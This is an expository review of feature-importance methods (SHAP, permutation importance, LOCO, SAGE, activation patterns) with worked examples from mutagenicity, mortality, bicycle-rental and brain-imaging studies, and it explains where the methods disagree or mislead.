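φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes when feature i is revealed, and averaging over all possible orders.

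Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only this formula satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A missing feature must get no credit. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its credit must not fall.

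With two features there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

A simplified version of the mutation model predicts 1 (mutagenic) if a compound contains an epoxide and isn't a steroid, and 0 otherwise. Half of the compounds contain an epoxide, one in ten is a steroid, and the two features are independent, so the average prediction is 0.45.

For a steroid that contains an epoxide, the average prediction rises from 0.45 to 0.9 when only the epoxide is known. It falls to 0 when the steroid structure is known, whether or not the epoxide is known too. The epoxide's SHAP value is therefore ½(0.9 − 0.45) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.225, and the steroid structure's is ½(0 − 0.45) + ½(0 − 0.9) = −0.675. They add up to −0.45, the prediction minus the average. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

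| Compound | Share of compounds | Prediction | SHAP value, epoxide | SHAP value, steroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxide, not a steroid | 45% | 1 | +0.475 | +0.075 |
| No epoxide, not a steroid | 45% | 0 | −0.475 | +0.025 |
| Epoxide, steroid | 5% | 0 | +0.225 | −0.675 |
| No epoxide, steroid | 5% | 0 | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| Mean absolute value | | | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Each SHAP value measures a departure from the average prediction, so the signed values of each feature average exactly 0 here, as they always do when the features are independent. Researchers therefore usually rank features by the mean absolute SHAP value. *A multi-stage stacking framework for accurate and interpretable life expectancy modeling* uses this ranking to help set priorities for public policy.

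In the table, the steroid feature's mean score is only a fifth of the epoxide feature's. But the steroid feature also has the largest single SHAP value, which occurs among the 5% of compounds where it cancels the effect of an epoxide. Its mean is low because these compounds are rare.

The SHAP values also obscure the exception. The epoxide gets +0.225 in a steroid, although removing it would leave the prediction at 0. This happens because the calculation averages over compounds that aren't steroids, where the epoxide does affect the prediction. Amoukou and Brunel found the same effect in their model with two formulas.

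In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) object that SHAP values can give little information about what would change a prediction. Suppose again that f = x₁ · x₂, with both features independent and averaging 0. The average prediction stays at 0 until both values are known, so each feature gets half the product. If x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, each gets 0.5, although a small change in x₂ would move the prediction 100 times as much as the same change in x₁. Kumar and colleagues describe a case with d features in which every feature gets f(x)/d, regardless of its value.

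SHAP values also depend on whether the calculation draws the missing features' values from the whole dataset or only from examples that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two methods give the same results only when the features are independent, and recommend that researchers report which one they used. If x₂ is a perfect copy of x₁ and the model is f = x₁, drawing from the whole dataset gives x₂ no credit, but drawing only from matching examples gives it half, so x₂ ties with x₁ in the ranking even though the model never uses it.

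### Rare but large effects on mortality

Computing SHAP values directly becomes impractical with many features, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) introduces TreeExplainer, a fast, exact method for models built from decision trees. This method let the team explain every prediction in a large dataset and compare the individual values with their average.

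One of their datasets came from a US health survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974. It had 79 features for 14,407 people. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 4,785 of them died before 1992. The model predicted each person's risk of death using thousands of small decision trees.

Lundberg and colleagues showed each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in a bar chart. They also made a beeswarm plot with one dot per person for each feature, placed according to the feature's effect on that person's predicted risk. Many medical measurements had short bars but a long tail of dots on the right, because they had little effect for most people but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few. High blood protein was one of these, according to *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020), an article from the Allen School, the team's university department.

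Almost all the rare, large effects raised the risk. Lundberg and colleagues take this to mean that abnormal measurements can point to an early death in many ways, but rarely to an unusually long life. The bar chart doesn't show whether effects raised or lowered the risk, because it uses absolute values.

The plots for single features also showed interactions. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. The model also predicted a higher risk for men than for women at every age, with the largest difference at about 60. These patterns in the model's predictions agree with some medical knowledge, but they don't show that changing a measurement would change someone's risk of death.

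A ranking is still a reasonable summary of what drives most predictions, and supplementing it with a beeswarm plot takes little extra work once the SHAP values exist. *Integrating the Hospital Frailty Risk Score into Explainable Machine Learning*, a study of pneumonia deaths in Chile, reports both, along with explanations for individual patients.

### Dropping features with low averages

Researchers often use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features to drop. The blood protein example is a reason for caution, since dropping a low-ranked feature could make predictions much worse for a few patients. A low average can also be misleading about a feature's importance across the whole dataset.

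*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer and colleagues, 2021) uses small constructed examples to argue that the conditions behind Shapley values can work against the aims of feature selection. In one example, three passengers who live along the same road would pay taxi fares of 3, 7 and 10 if they travelled alone. A shared taxi costs as much as the longest trip, and the Shapley formula divides the 10 into shares of 1, 3 and 6. This is a fair way to split a bill, but if the passengers are features and the fares measure how much each improves a model's accuracy, the third feature achieves the full improvement alone, and the other two get 40% of the credit despite being redundant.

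*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives a statistical example with the same structure. X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the target is X₃ plus noise, where X₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1. Used alone, X₁, X₂ and X₃ explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the target's variance, respectively. Their Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, although X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known.

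A low-ranked feature can also be the one to keep. Suppose features B and C carry the same information, which adds 8 points of accuracy, and feature A carries different information, which adds 2. B and C split the credit for their 8 points, so their Shapley values are 4 each, while A's is 2. Keeping the top two features gives 8 points, but keeping A with either of the others gives all 10. A is the only feature whose removal alone would reduce accuracy. Fryer and colleagues give a similar example about a player who holds a secret.

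These examples divide up a model's accuracy, whereas a SHAP value divides up one prediction. The bicycle rental case covers SAGE, which is based on accuracy. But both kinds of score average a feature's contribution over many subsets of features, and that average can differ from what the feature adds to the other features in the final model.

Zheng and Raskutti therefore replace the average with the minimum. In their example, X₁ and X₂ each add nothing in at least one order, so each scores 0, while X₃ always adds at least 1. The method assumes that if a feature adds nothing to one set of features, it will add nothing to any larger set. XOR breaks this assumption. Each XOR feature adds nothing alone, so both would score 0 and a researcher would drop them. Two perfect copies of a useful feature would also score 0, because neither adds anything once the other is known.

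Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, asked whether it is safe to discard a feature whose SHAP value is exactly 0 for every example in the data, the most extreme form of the practice. They found that it isn't always safe. In their counterexample, a model of points on a ring, one feature affects the predictions but has a SHAP value of 0 everywhere on the ring.

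A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the examples have x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0. The other half have x₂ = 0, with x₁ equally often +1 and −1. The model predicts x₁ when x₂ = 0, and −3x₁ when x₂ = 1. Whenever x₂ = 1 in the data, both x₁ and the prediction are 0, so every prediction equals x₁.

Now consider the example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If only x₁ is known, the SHAP calculation averages the prediction 1 (for x₂ = 0) with the prediction −3 (for x₂ = 1), which gives −1. If only x₂ is known, the average is 0. With both known, the prediction is 1. The SHAP value of x₁ is therefore

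½(−1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.

It is also 0 for all the other examples, and x₂ gets all the credit. The calculation goes wrong because it uses the combination x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, which never occurs in the data.

Such exact cancellation is unlikely to arise by accident, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation program to build their ring. But a model can behave strangely on combinations it never saw in training, and someone can exploit this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that used such combinations to make an unfair model look fair.

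Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The shuffled data include the missing combinations, and in the small example the mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is 0 for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model doesn't depend on it for any of them. For values close to 0, suppose the model's predictions lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then there is a function g that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

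average of (f − g)² < d² · ε.

They prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, a popular approximation, with an extra term for sampling error.

The theorem makes the practice safe in principle, but the bound is loose when there are many features. Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared difference of at most 0.25 from any model whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. With the 142 features of the mutation data, the bound is below 0.25 only when the mean absolute SHAP value is below about 0.000012. The average also includes the shuffled data, so the difference could be larger on the combinations of feature values that really occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better methods for eliminating features, and offer theirs as a correction for researchers who already use SHAP values.

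### Grouping examples before averaging

An average is less likely to hide an exception if researchers first group examples that have similar effects. Baehrens and colleagues knew enough chemistry to pick out steroids, but a computer can also group examples by their explanations.

Lundberg and colleagues did this with the mortality data by clustering people by their SHAP values instead of their measurements. Two people with different measurements can share a group if the model gives them a similar risk for similar reasons. The groups included young people with signs of inflammation, underweight people aged 65 to 75, and people with high blood pressure at an early age. Clustering by measurements would treat them all as equally relevant, so features unrelated to mortality could determine the groups. Amoukou and Brunel's regional method also groups examples before averaging.

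Grouping by date can help find faults in a model already in use. Lundberg and colleagues simulated a hospital model that predicts how long procedures take, and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error. When they used SHAP values to divide the error among the features and plotted each feature's share over time, the contribution of the room 6 feature changed clearly at the swap. The same method revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary problem with the hospital's electronic records that affected the general anaesthesia feature.

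## Bicycle rentals: two importance measures that disagree

A mean absolute SHAP value measures how far a feature moves a model's predictions, but not whether it makes them more accurate. Other dataset-level measures score a feature by how much removing it raises the model's error. Researchers can remove a feature in several ways, and these can produce different rankings of the same features.

In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) begin with a well-known dataset of how many bicycles people rented on each of 731 days, with 12 features such as temperature, humidity, season and day of the week. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it explained 90% of the variance in rentals on test days. They then ranked the features by permutation importance and by LOCO. Temperature, season, humidity and the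 number of days since the start of 2011 made the top six in both rankings, but in different positions. A scientist who wants to know what rentals depend on can't tell from the rankings alone which one to use.

### Four ways to take a feature away

Here f is the trained model, L is the loss (for example, squared error), E is the average over new examples, and X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except Xⱼ.

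Permutation importance keeps the model and shuffles one column of the data:

PFI(j) = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

Here X̃ⱼ is the feature's value from another, randomly chosen example. Shuffling keeps the feature's overall distribution but breaks its connection with the target and the other features.

LOCO deletes the column and trains a new model f₋ⱼ on what is left:

LOCO(j) = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

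The new model can make up for the missing feature by relying more on related ones.

Conditional importance uses the same formula as permutation importance, but draws X̃ⱼ only from values plausible given the example's other features. For a day in January, it would replace the temperature with another winter temperature. The replacement removes only the part of the feature's connection with the target that the other features don't account for.

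SAGE applies the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy. If f_S is the model's average prediction when it knows only the features in a set S, the value of that set is

v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))],

where f_∅ is the average prediction with no features known. The SAGE value of feature j is the average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all sets S of other features, with the same weights as in a SHAP value. There are two versions, as there are for SHAP values. Marginal SAGE fills in the unknown features from the whole dataset, while conditional SAGE uses only values that fit the known ones.

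All four need test examples that the model didn't train on. Ewald and colleagues cite earlier work in which pure-noise features looked important because the researchers measured importance on the training data.

### Why correlated features change the ranking

A constructed example shows how two correct measures can disagree. Let

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.5·X₃ + noise,

where every feature has a variance of 1, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.95, and X₃ is independent of both. Suppose the model has learned this formula exactly and the loss is the squared error.

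| Feature | Permutation importance | Conditional importance | LOCO | Conditional SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 0.195 | 0.0975 | 1.95 |
| X₂ | 2 | 0.195 | 0.0975 | 1.95 |
| X₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Shuffling X₁ replaces it with an unrelated value, and the average squared difference between two unrelated values is twice the variance, or 2. Deleting X₁ raises the error much less, because a retrained model can estimate X₁ from X₂. The model loses only the part of X₁ that X₂ can't predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Permutation importance therefore ranks X₃ last, while LOCO ranks it first.

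Temperature, season and month overlap similarly in the bicycle data. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features at the top of the permutation ranking tend to share information with other features, or may not be associated with rentals at all. They also conclude from the LOCO scores that at least the weather category, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday each add information that the other features don't. Humidity and the day count are missing from that list, although the paper's introduction places both in LOCO's top six.

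LOCO can also mislead. In the table, X₁ and X₂ each score about 0.1, but deleting both would raise the squared error by 3.9. Someone who dropped every feature with a low LOCO score would lose most of the signal. Ewald and colleagues describe a generalisation of LOCO that deletes a group of features at once, which would reveal the problem.

LOCO suits a hospital deciding whether to pay for one more measurement, but not a biologist looking for every gene that carries a signal. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) points out that measures like LOCO treat signal shared by related genes as redundant.

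### Importance without association

Permutation importance has a more serious problem than giving full credit to overlapping features. It can give credit to a feature that says nothing about the target. Ewald and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample. Let Y and X₁ be independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, and let the model be

f(x) = x₁ − x₂.

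On real data the two terms cancel, so the model always predicts 0. No model can do better, since neither feature is related to Y. The squared error is the variance of Y, which is 1.

Shuffling X₁ stops the terms from cancelling. The error becomes Y − X̃₁ + X₂, whose three terms are independent and each have a variance of 1, so the average squared error rises to 3. The permutation importance of X₁ is 3 − 1 = 2, although X₁ is independent of Y.

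The model 10x₁ − 10x₂ also predicts 0 for every real example, but its permutation importance for X₁ is 200 instead of 2, so the model's behaviour on real data doesn't determine the score. LOCO gives 0 because a model retrained on X₂ alone can still predict 0. Conditional importance also gives 0, because the only plausible value of X₁ given X₂ is the one it already has.

The error rises because shuffling creates examples in which x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happens in the data. Shuffling the temperatures in the bicycle data could likewise produce a January day with July heat. The model then has to extrapolate, predicting for combinations far from its training data. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) cites Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) for this criticism. Hooker's team proposed two kinds of remedy, which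 can be combined: shuffling the feature only in ways that fit the other features, and retraining the model after shuffling. Retraining on a shuffled column amounts to LOCO, because the column no longer carries any information.

According to Ewald and colleagues, Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional shuffling for random forests in 2008. It requires a second model that predicts the shuffled feature from all the others, and an error in that model can distort the importance score.

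### What each measure can show

Ewald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of association that a scientist might want to infer. A feature is associated with the target on its own if it helps to predict the target when no other feature is known. It is associated given all the other features if it helps when they are known, which Kohavi and John called strong relevance. Neither kind implies the other, since a noisy copy of a useful feature has only the first and an XOR feature has only the second.

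The table gives their results for each measure. "Best possible" means that no model could have a lower average loss.

| Measure | What a nonzero score shows | Assumptions | What a score of zero needs to show the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Association alone | Among examples with the same target value, the feature is independent of the others | The same, plus independence from the others overall and the best possible model under cross-entropy |
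| Marginal SAGE, v({j}) | Association alone | Best possible model; feature independent of the others | The same, under cross-entropy |
| Conditional SAGE, v({j}), or a new model trained on this feature only | Association alone | Best possible model | The same, under cross-entropy |
| Conditional importance | Association given all the others | None about the model | Best possible model under cross-entropy |
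| LOCO | Association given all the others | Best possible models with and without the feature | The same, under cross-entropy |
| Full conditional SAGE value | Association given at least one set of other features, which may be empty | Best possible model | The same, under cross-entropy |

Conditional importance needs no assumption about the model. If a feature adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known, replacing its value with another that is plausible given those features does not change the distribution of the data. The average error of any model, even a bad one, therefore stays the same. The method does assume that the researcher can draw plausible values correctly.

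What a zero importance score means depends on the loss. A model that minimizes squared error learns only the average of the target. If a feature affects how widely the target varies but not its average, the best model does not use it, and its importance is 0 even though the feature and target are associated. Cross-entropy penalizes a model according to the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the best model under that loss must learn the whole distribution.

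Researchers can rarely meet these conditions in full. Ewald and colleagues say that it is virtually impossible to be certain of having the best possible model, and that the independence assumptions behind permutation importance are typically unrealistic. To learn only whether a feature is associated with the target, they suggest skipping the model and testing the two directly, for example with mutual information.

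### Five features with a known answer

Ewald and colleagues also tested the measures on simulated data. They drew X₁, X₃ and X₅ independently from a standard normal distribution, made X₂ an almost exact copy of X₁ and X₄ a noisier copy of X₃, and set

Y = X₄ + X₅ + X₄·X₅ + noise.

They generated 10,000 examples and used 70% of them to train a random forest and a linear model with all pairwise products. Both models explained more than 99% of the variance, with test errors of 0.0189 for the random forest and 0.0103 for the linear model.

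For association alone, the correct answer is X₃, X₄ and X₅. Conditional SAGE applied to one feature at a time found all three, as did new models trained on single features. Permutation importance found X₄ and X₅ but missed X₃, presumably because the models used X₄ instead.

With the linear model, permutation importance also flagged X₁ and X₂, which are unrelated to Y. The model had learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, as in the counterexample above. On real data this term is negligible, with a standard deviation of about 0.0004. Shuffling X₁ makes the term alone add about 0.26 to the squared error, 25 times the model's entire test error, so permutation scores can be misleading even when the model is accurate.

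The paper says that only X₅ is associated with Y given all the other features, and that LOCO and conditional importance correctly identified it. But X₅ can't be the only one, because the equation for Y contains X₄, and X₃ doesn't determine X₄ exactly. X₄ differs from X₃ by noise that affects Y and can't be inferred from the other features.

The effect is easy to overlook because it is small. The paper writes the noise in X₄ and in Y as N(0, 0.1). The 0.1 must be a standard deviation, since a variance of 0.1 would make a test error of 0.0103 impossible. The best possible models would then lose the following amounts.

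| Feature | Associated alone | Associated given the others | Rise in squared error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | No | No | 0 |
| X₂ | No | No | 0 |
| X₃ | Yes | No | 0 |
| X₄ | Yes | Yes | 0.02 |
| X₅ | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |

Ewald and colleagues plotted each score relative to the highest one, and on that scale X₄ should get about 0.01. But the noise in Y sets a minimum error of 0.01, so losing X₄ would triple the error of the best model. A feature can score close to zero relative to a dominant one and still matter to someone who needs precise predictions.

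### A correction to the table

Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute the rows on permutation importance and marginal SAGE. They argue that if a feature adds nothing once the others are known, the best possible model doesn't use it. Shuffling the feature then changes no predictions, so its permutation importance is 0, even if it is strongly associated with the target on its own. For an ideal model, permutation importance therefore reflects association given all the other features, as LOCO does.

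They show that this doesn't contradict the proofs by Ewald and colleagues. Where Ewald's team used a score of zero to rule out a feature's association with the target on its own, the assumptions are strong enough that the score also rules out association given the other features. But the correction means that a permutation importance of 0 from an excellent model is weak evidence that a feature is unrelated to the target, as with X₃ in the simulation.

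The same reasoning applies to marginal SAGE, which gives 0 to a feature that the model ignores because the feature gets no credit for any set. Conditional SAGE may still give it credit, which makes the names confusing. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.6, only one of which affects the target. In theory, conditional SAGE gives 18% of the total credit to the feature that doesn't affect the target.

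Reyero Lobo and colleagues go further and claim that marginal SAGE is 0 only for features that add nothing. Their proof covers only one direction, and the claim fails for the single-feature version, v({j}). If the target is the product x₁ · x₂ from the earlier SHAP example, each feature scores 0, because knowing it alone doesn't change the average prediction.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also reran the bicycle example with several kinds of model, repeating each experiment at least 50 times. Permutation importance, LOCO and conditional importance all gave the year a score of about 0. Conditional SAGE and models trained on the year alone gave it a positive score. The researchers take this as evidence against the warning that permutation importance can reward features merely for being correlated with useful ones.

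The year is an odd test case, however. The 731 days are the whole of 2011 and 2012, so if the features include the day count, as they did for Ewald and colleagues, the year can be worked out from it. That breaks the correction's assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others, and a different model could have relied on the year instead. In a more convincing second test, Ewald and colleagues added an artificial feature with a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real ones, and its permutation importance was again 0.

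Reyero Lobo and colleagues call the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ an estimation problem caused by two nearly identical features, and say the ideal model wouldn't contain it. This is true, but a scientist has to work with the model that training produced. Nearly identical features also occur in real data, as with the two riboflavin genes. In their own simulations, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that irrelevant features sometimes got small positive scores in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models when correlations were high.

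With squared error and the best possible models, conditional importance is always exactly twice LOCO, as in the table with X₁, X₂ and X₃, so the two measures don't disagree even though their scores differ. Du and colleagues also find that they measure the same quantity. In the bicycle data, methods that estimate this quantity gave similar rankings, but the LOCO scores varied more from run to run because each one requires retraining the model.

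### Combining models before measuring importance

One way to reduce this variation is to train many models, then either average a feature's importance scores across them or average their predictions and measure importance once. The two methods can give different results because a loss such as squared error isn't linear in the predictions. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares them and recommends averaging the predictions first.

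Their argument for LOCO begins with a model's excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best possible model. With a large test set, the mistake in a LOCO score is approximately

(excess error without the feature) − (excess error with it).

Averaging the scores of ten models leaves the average excess errors as they were, so any systematic mistake remains. Averaging the predictions makes a better model, which reduces the excess errors themselves. For squared error and B models whose predictions have a correlation of ρ, Paillard and colleagues derive

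mistake of the combined model ≈ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B) · (mistake of the averaged scores).

With ten models and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so combining the models removes almost half of the error. The factor is a rough guide because the derivation assumes that the models' systematic bias is the same with and without the feature.

They found gains for both LOCO and SAGE in simulations with random forests and neural networks. Conditional importance barely changed, as their theory predicts. It compares the same model's errors on two versions of the data, so most of the excess error cancels.

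Paillard and colleagues then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins with the strongest individual linear associations and trained ten models based on decision trees. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the single models. Both methods gave high ranks to known markers of obesity, such as the hormone leptin. The combined model also gave clearer scores to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins related to insulin. The error bars on their averaged scores largely overlapped zero.

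The biology makes these two proteins plausible, but nobody knows the true ranking, so the simulations are stronger evidence for the method. The ten models' settings varied widely, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1. Some of the models were probably poor, which would make the gain from combining them look larger. The first step filtered features one at a time, so it could have missed interactions.

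### Tabular foundation models

A better model should give better importance scores, and since the bicycle study a new kind of model, the tabular foundation model, has become a strong competitor on small and medium-sized tables. It is a pre-trained network that takes a table of labelled examples as input and predicts the targets of new rows without adjusting its weights to the new dataset. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tested whether two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, also recover the right importance scores.

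Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated 48 kinds of dataset, with 200 or 1,000 training examples, 10 or 50 features and three levels of correlation, and generated 50 datasets of each kind. Some features affected the target, some were only correlated with one that did, and the rest were noise. They could calculate the true importance of every feature from the formulas. They compared the foundation models with three popular programs for boosted trees, which build each decision tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and with the elastic net, a linear model related to the lasso.

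The table shows average results for targets with curved relationships. The first row shows the share of the truly important features that a method ranked at the top. The other rows show the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, excluding noise features.

| Type of importance | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone: share found | 94% | 91% | 77–85% |
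| Given all the others (LOCO): ranking | 0.81–0.82 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Conditional SAGE: ranking | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

The foundation models had a clear advantage in measuring how well a feature predicts alone, a smaller one with LOCO, and almost none with SAGE. The SAGE results cover only datasets with 10 features, because SAGE required too much computation with 50.

Part of the first advantage may come from how the boosted trees were set up. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the trees' settings using all the features and kept them when training on a single feature, where a much simpler model would often do better. They acknowledge that this could have caused overfitting. Results for a target that depended only on products of features support this explanation. Each feature's true importance alone was 0, but the boosted trees' scores differed from 0 by a total of 1.7 to 6.5 times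 the target's variance, compared with 0.07 and 0.32 times for the foundation models.

The elastic net did well when the true relationships were linear. With LOCO, it found only 52% of the important features when the relationships were curved and 37% when they were products, which a linear model can't represent.

When features were highly correlated, LOCO could still find fewer of the important ones with the foundation models than with boosted trees. With 1,000 examples, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 within related pairs and a target made only of products, it found 67% with TabPFN-3 and 57% with TabICLv2, but 75% on average with boosted trees. Yet across all the datasets with such targets, both foundation models predicted more accurately than any of the boosted trees.

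## Brain imaging: features that help prediction but carry no signal

Neuroscientists train classifiers to predict from brain recordings what a person is doing or perceiving. The features might be voltages at electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or signals related to blood flow at points in the brain (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI). Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a feature unrelated to the target can get a large weight because it cancels noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A large weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that activity at that place is related to the task, even when the model is linear and perfectly accurate.

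Suppressors do no harm if the goal is to let a paralysed patient control a computer, since only accuracy matters there. But a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs to know where the signal comes from, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the weights.

### A heartbeat in two channels

Suppose that y is the brain activity of interest and d is interference from the heartbeat. One channel records both, and the other records only the heartbeat:

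x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d.

Suppose the first channel measures x₁ = y + d and the second measures x₂ = d, where y and d are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting the second channel from the first gives y exactly, so the best model for predicting y has weights of 1 and −1. The two weights are equally large, although x₂ is independent of y.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
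|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 | How does the model combine the channels? |
| Correlation with y | 0.71 | 0 | Does the channel say anything about y by itself? |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 | How much would the error rise if we retrained without the channel? |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 | How much would this model's error rise if we shuffled the channel? |

A correlation filter would discard x₂, but without x₂ the best prediction is x₁/2 and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.5, half the variance of y. Both results are correct, but an engineer choosing which sensors to keep needs the LOCO score, while a scientist looking for the source of y needs the correlation.

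The model in the bicycle section also had the form x₁ − x₂, but neither feature helped prediction there, and LOCO gave both a score of 0. Here x₂ improves the predictions, so LOCO still gives it a positive score after retraining the model without it.

A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has almost none. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. The second channel's weight is larger partly because that channel varies much less. If both channels had the same standard deviation, the second would have less than half the weight of the first.

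Suppressors can also be measurements from a time when the signal is absent. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. Both measurements get large weights, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus arrived.

### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues correct the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the features:

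a ∝ Σw.

Here w is the list of weights, Σ is the covariance matrix, and a is what they call the activation pattern. In the heartbeat example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The calculation is therefore

- for x₁: 2 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 1
- for x₂: 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0.

The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal. Each entry is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, and describes how strongly the signal appears in that channel. The weights instead describe how to extract the signal from the channels. They are proportional to the pattern if the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, which is rarely true of brain recordings.

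For a linear model trained by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target. A researcher could calculate that covariance without training a model, so here the correction is equivalent to scoring features one at a time. It can add information beyond those scores when training includes a penalty on the weights, or when there is no known target and the model must estimate the signal from the features alone.

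Penalties that drive weights to zero, such as the lasso's, don't solve the problem. A model may need the suppressor to predict well, so a short list of features can still include it.

### Simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 64 channels in a square grid and 1,000 measurements. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and strong interference in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, with and without penalties, and compared each result with the true pattern of the signal.

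| Result | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96–0.99 |
| Corrected weights | 0.96–0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The simulated data followed the linear model that the correction assumes, so the correction should work well here.

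The team also analysed five minutes of EEG from one person sitting with eyes closed in a parked car. They extracted five rhythms of about 10 Hz, then tested whether a single electrical source in the brain could explain each one. The best-fitting sources had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights. The sources for the patterns were in brain areas known to produce such rhythms. Nobody knew the true sources, but the result is good evidence that the patterns are physically plausible and the weights aren't.

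The difference was smaller in recordings from a macaque's visual cortex, which combined fMRI with an electrode in the brain. The weights were already largest in the right places, and the correction mainly smoothed the picture. Researchers still use the method. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to the weights of support vector machines.

The quality of a pattern depends on the model. If the model's output still contains interference, channels with that interference will also show up in the pattern. A large artefact that is slightly correlated with the target can also have a higher covariance with it than a weak brain signal does. The formula applies only to linear models. For nonlinear ones, Haufe and colleagues suggest fitting a second model that predicts the features from the first model's output, but there is usually no simple formula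 for the result.

### Benchmarks with known suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) adapted the simulation to test explanation methods in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence). They generated 100 sets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, at five signal strengths, with the signal and the interference in the same corners as before. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each set and used the other 200 for validation.

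They counted a pixel as important if it was associated with the class on its own. A method's score is the area under the ROC curve for telling important pixels from unimportant ones, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the per-example methods in the table, they averaged each pixel's absolute scores over the validation images. The results are for the stronger signals, including one at which the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate.

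| Method | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected weights | Dataset | Close to 1 |
| FIRM | Dataset | Close to 1 |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution | Per example | Close to 1 |
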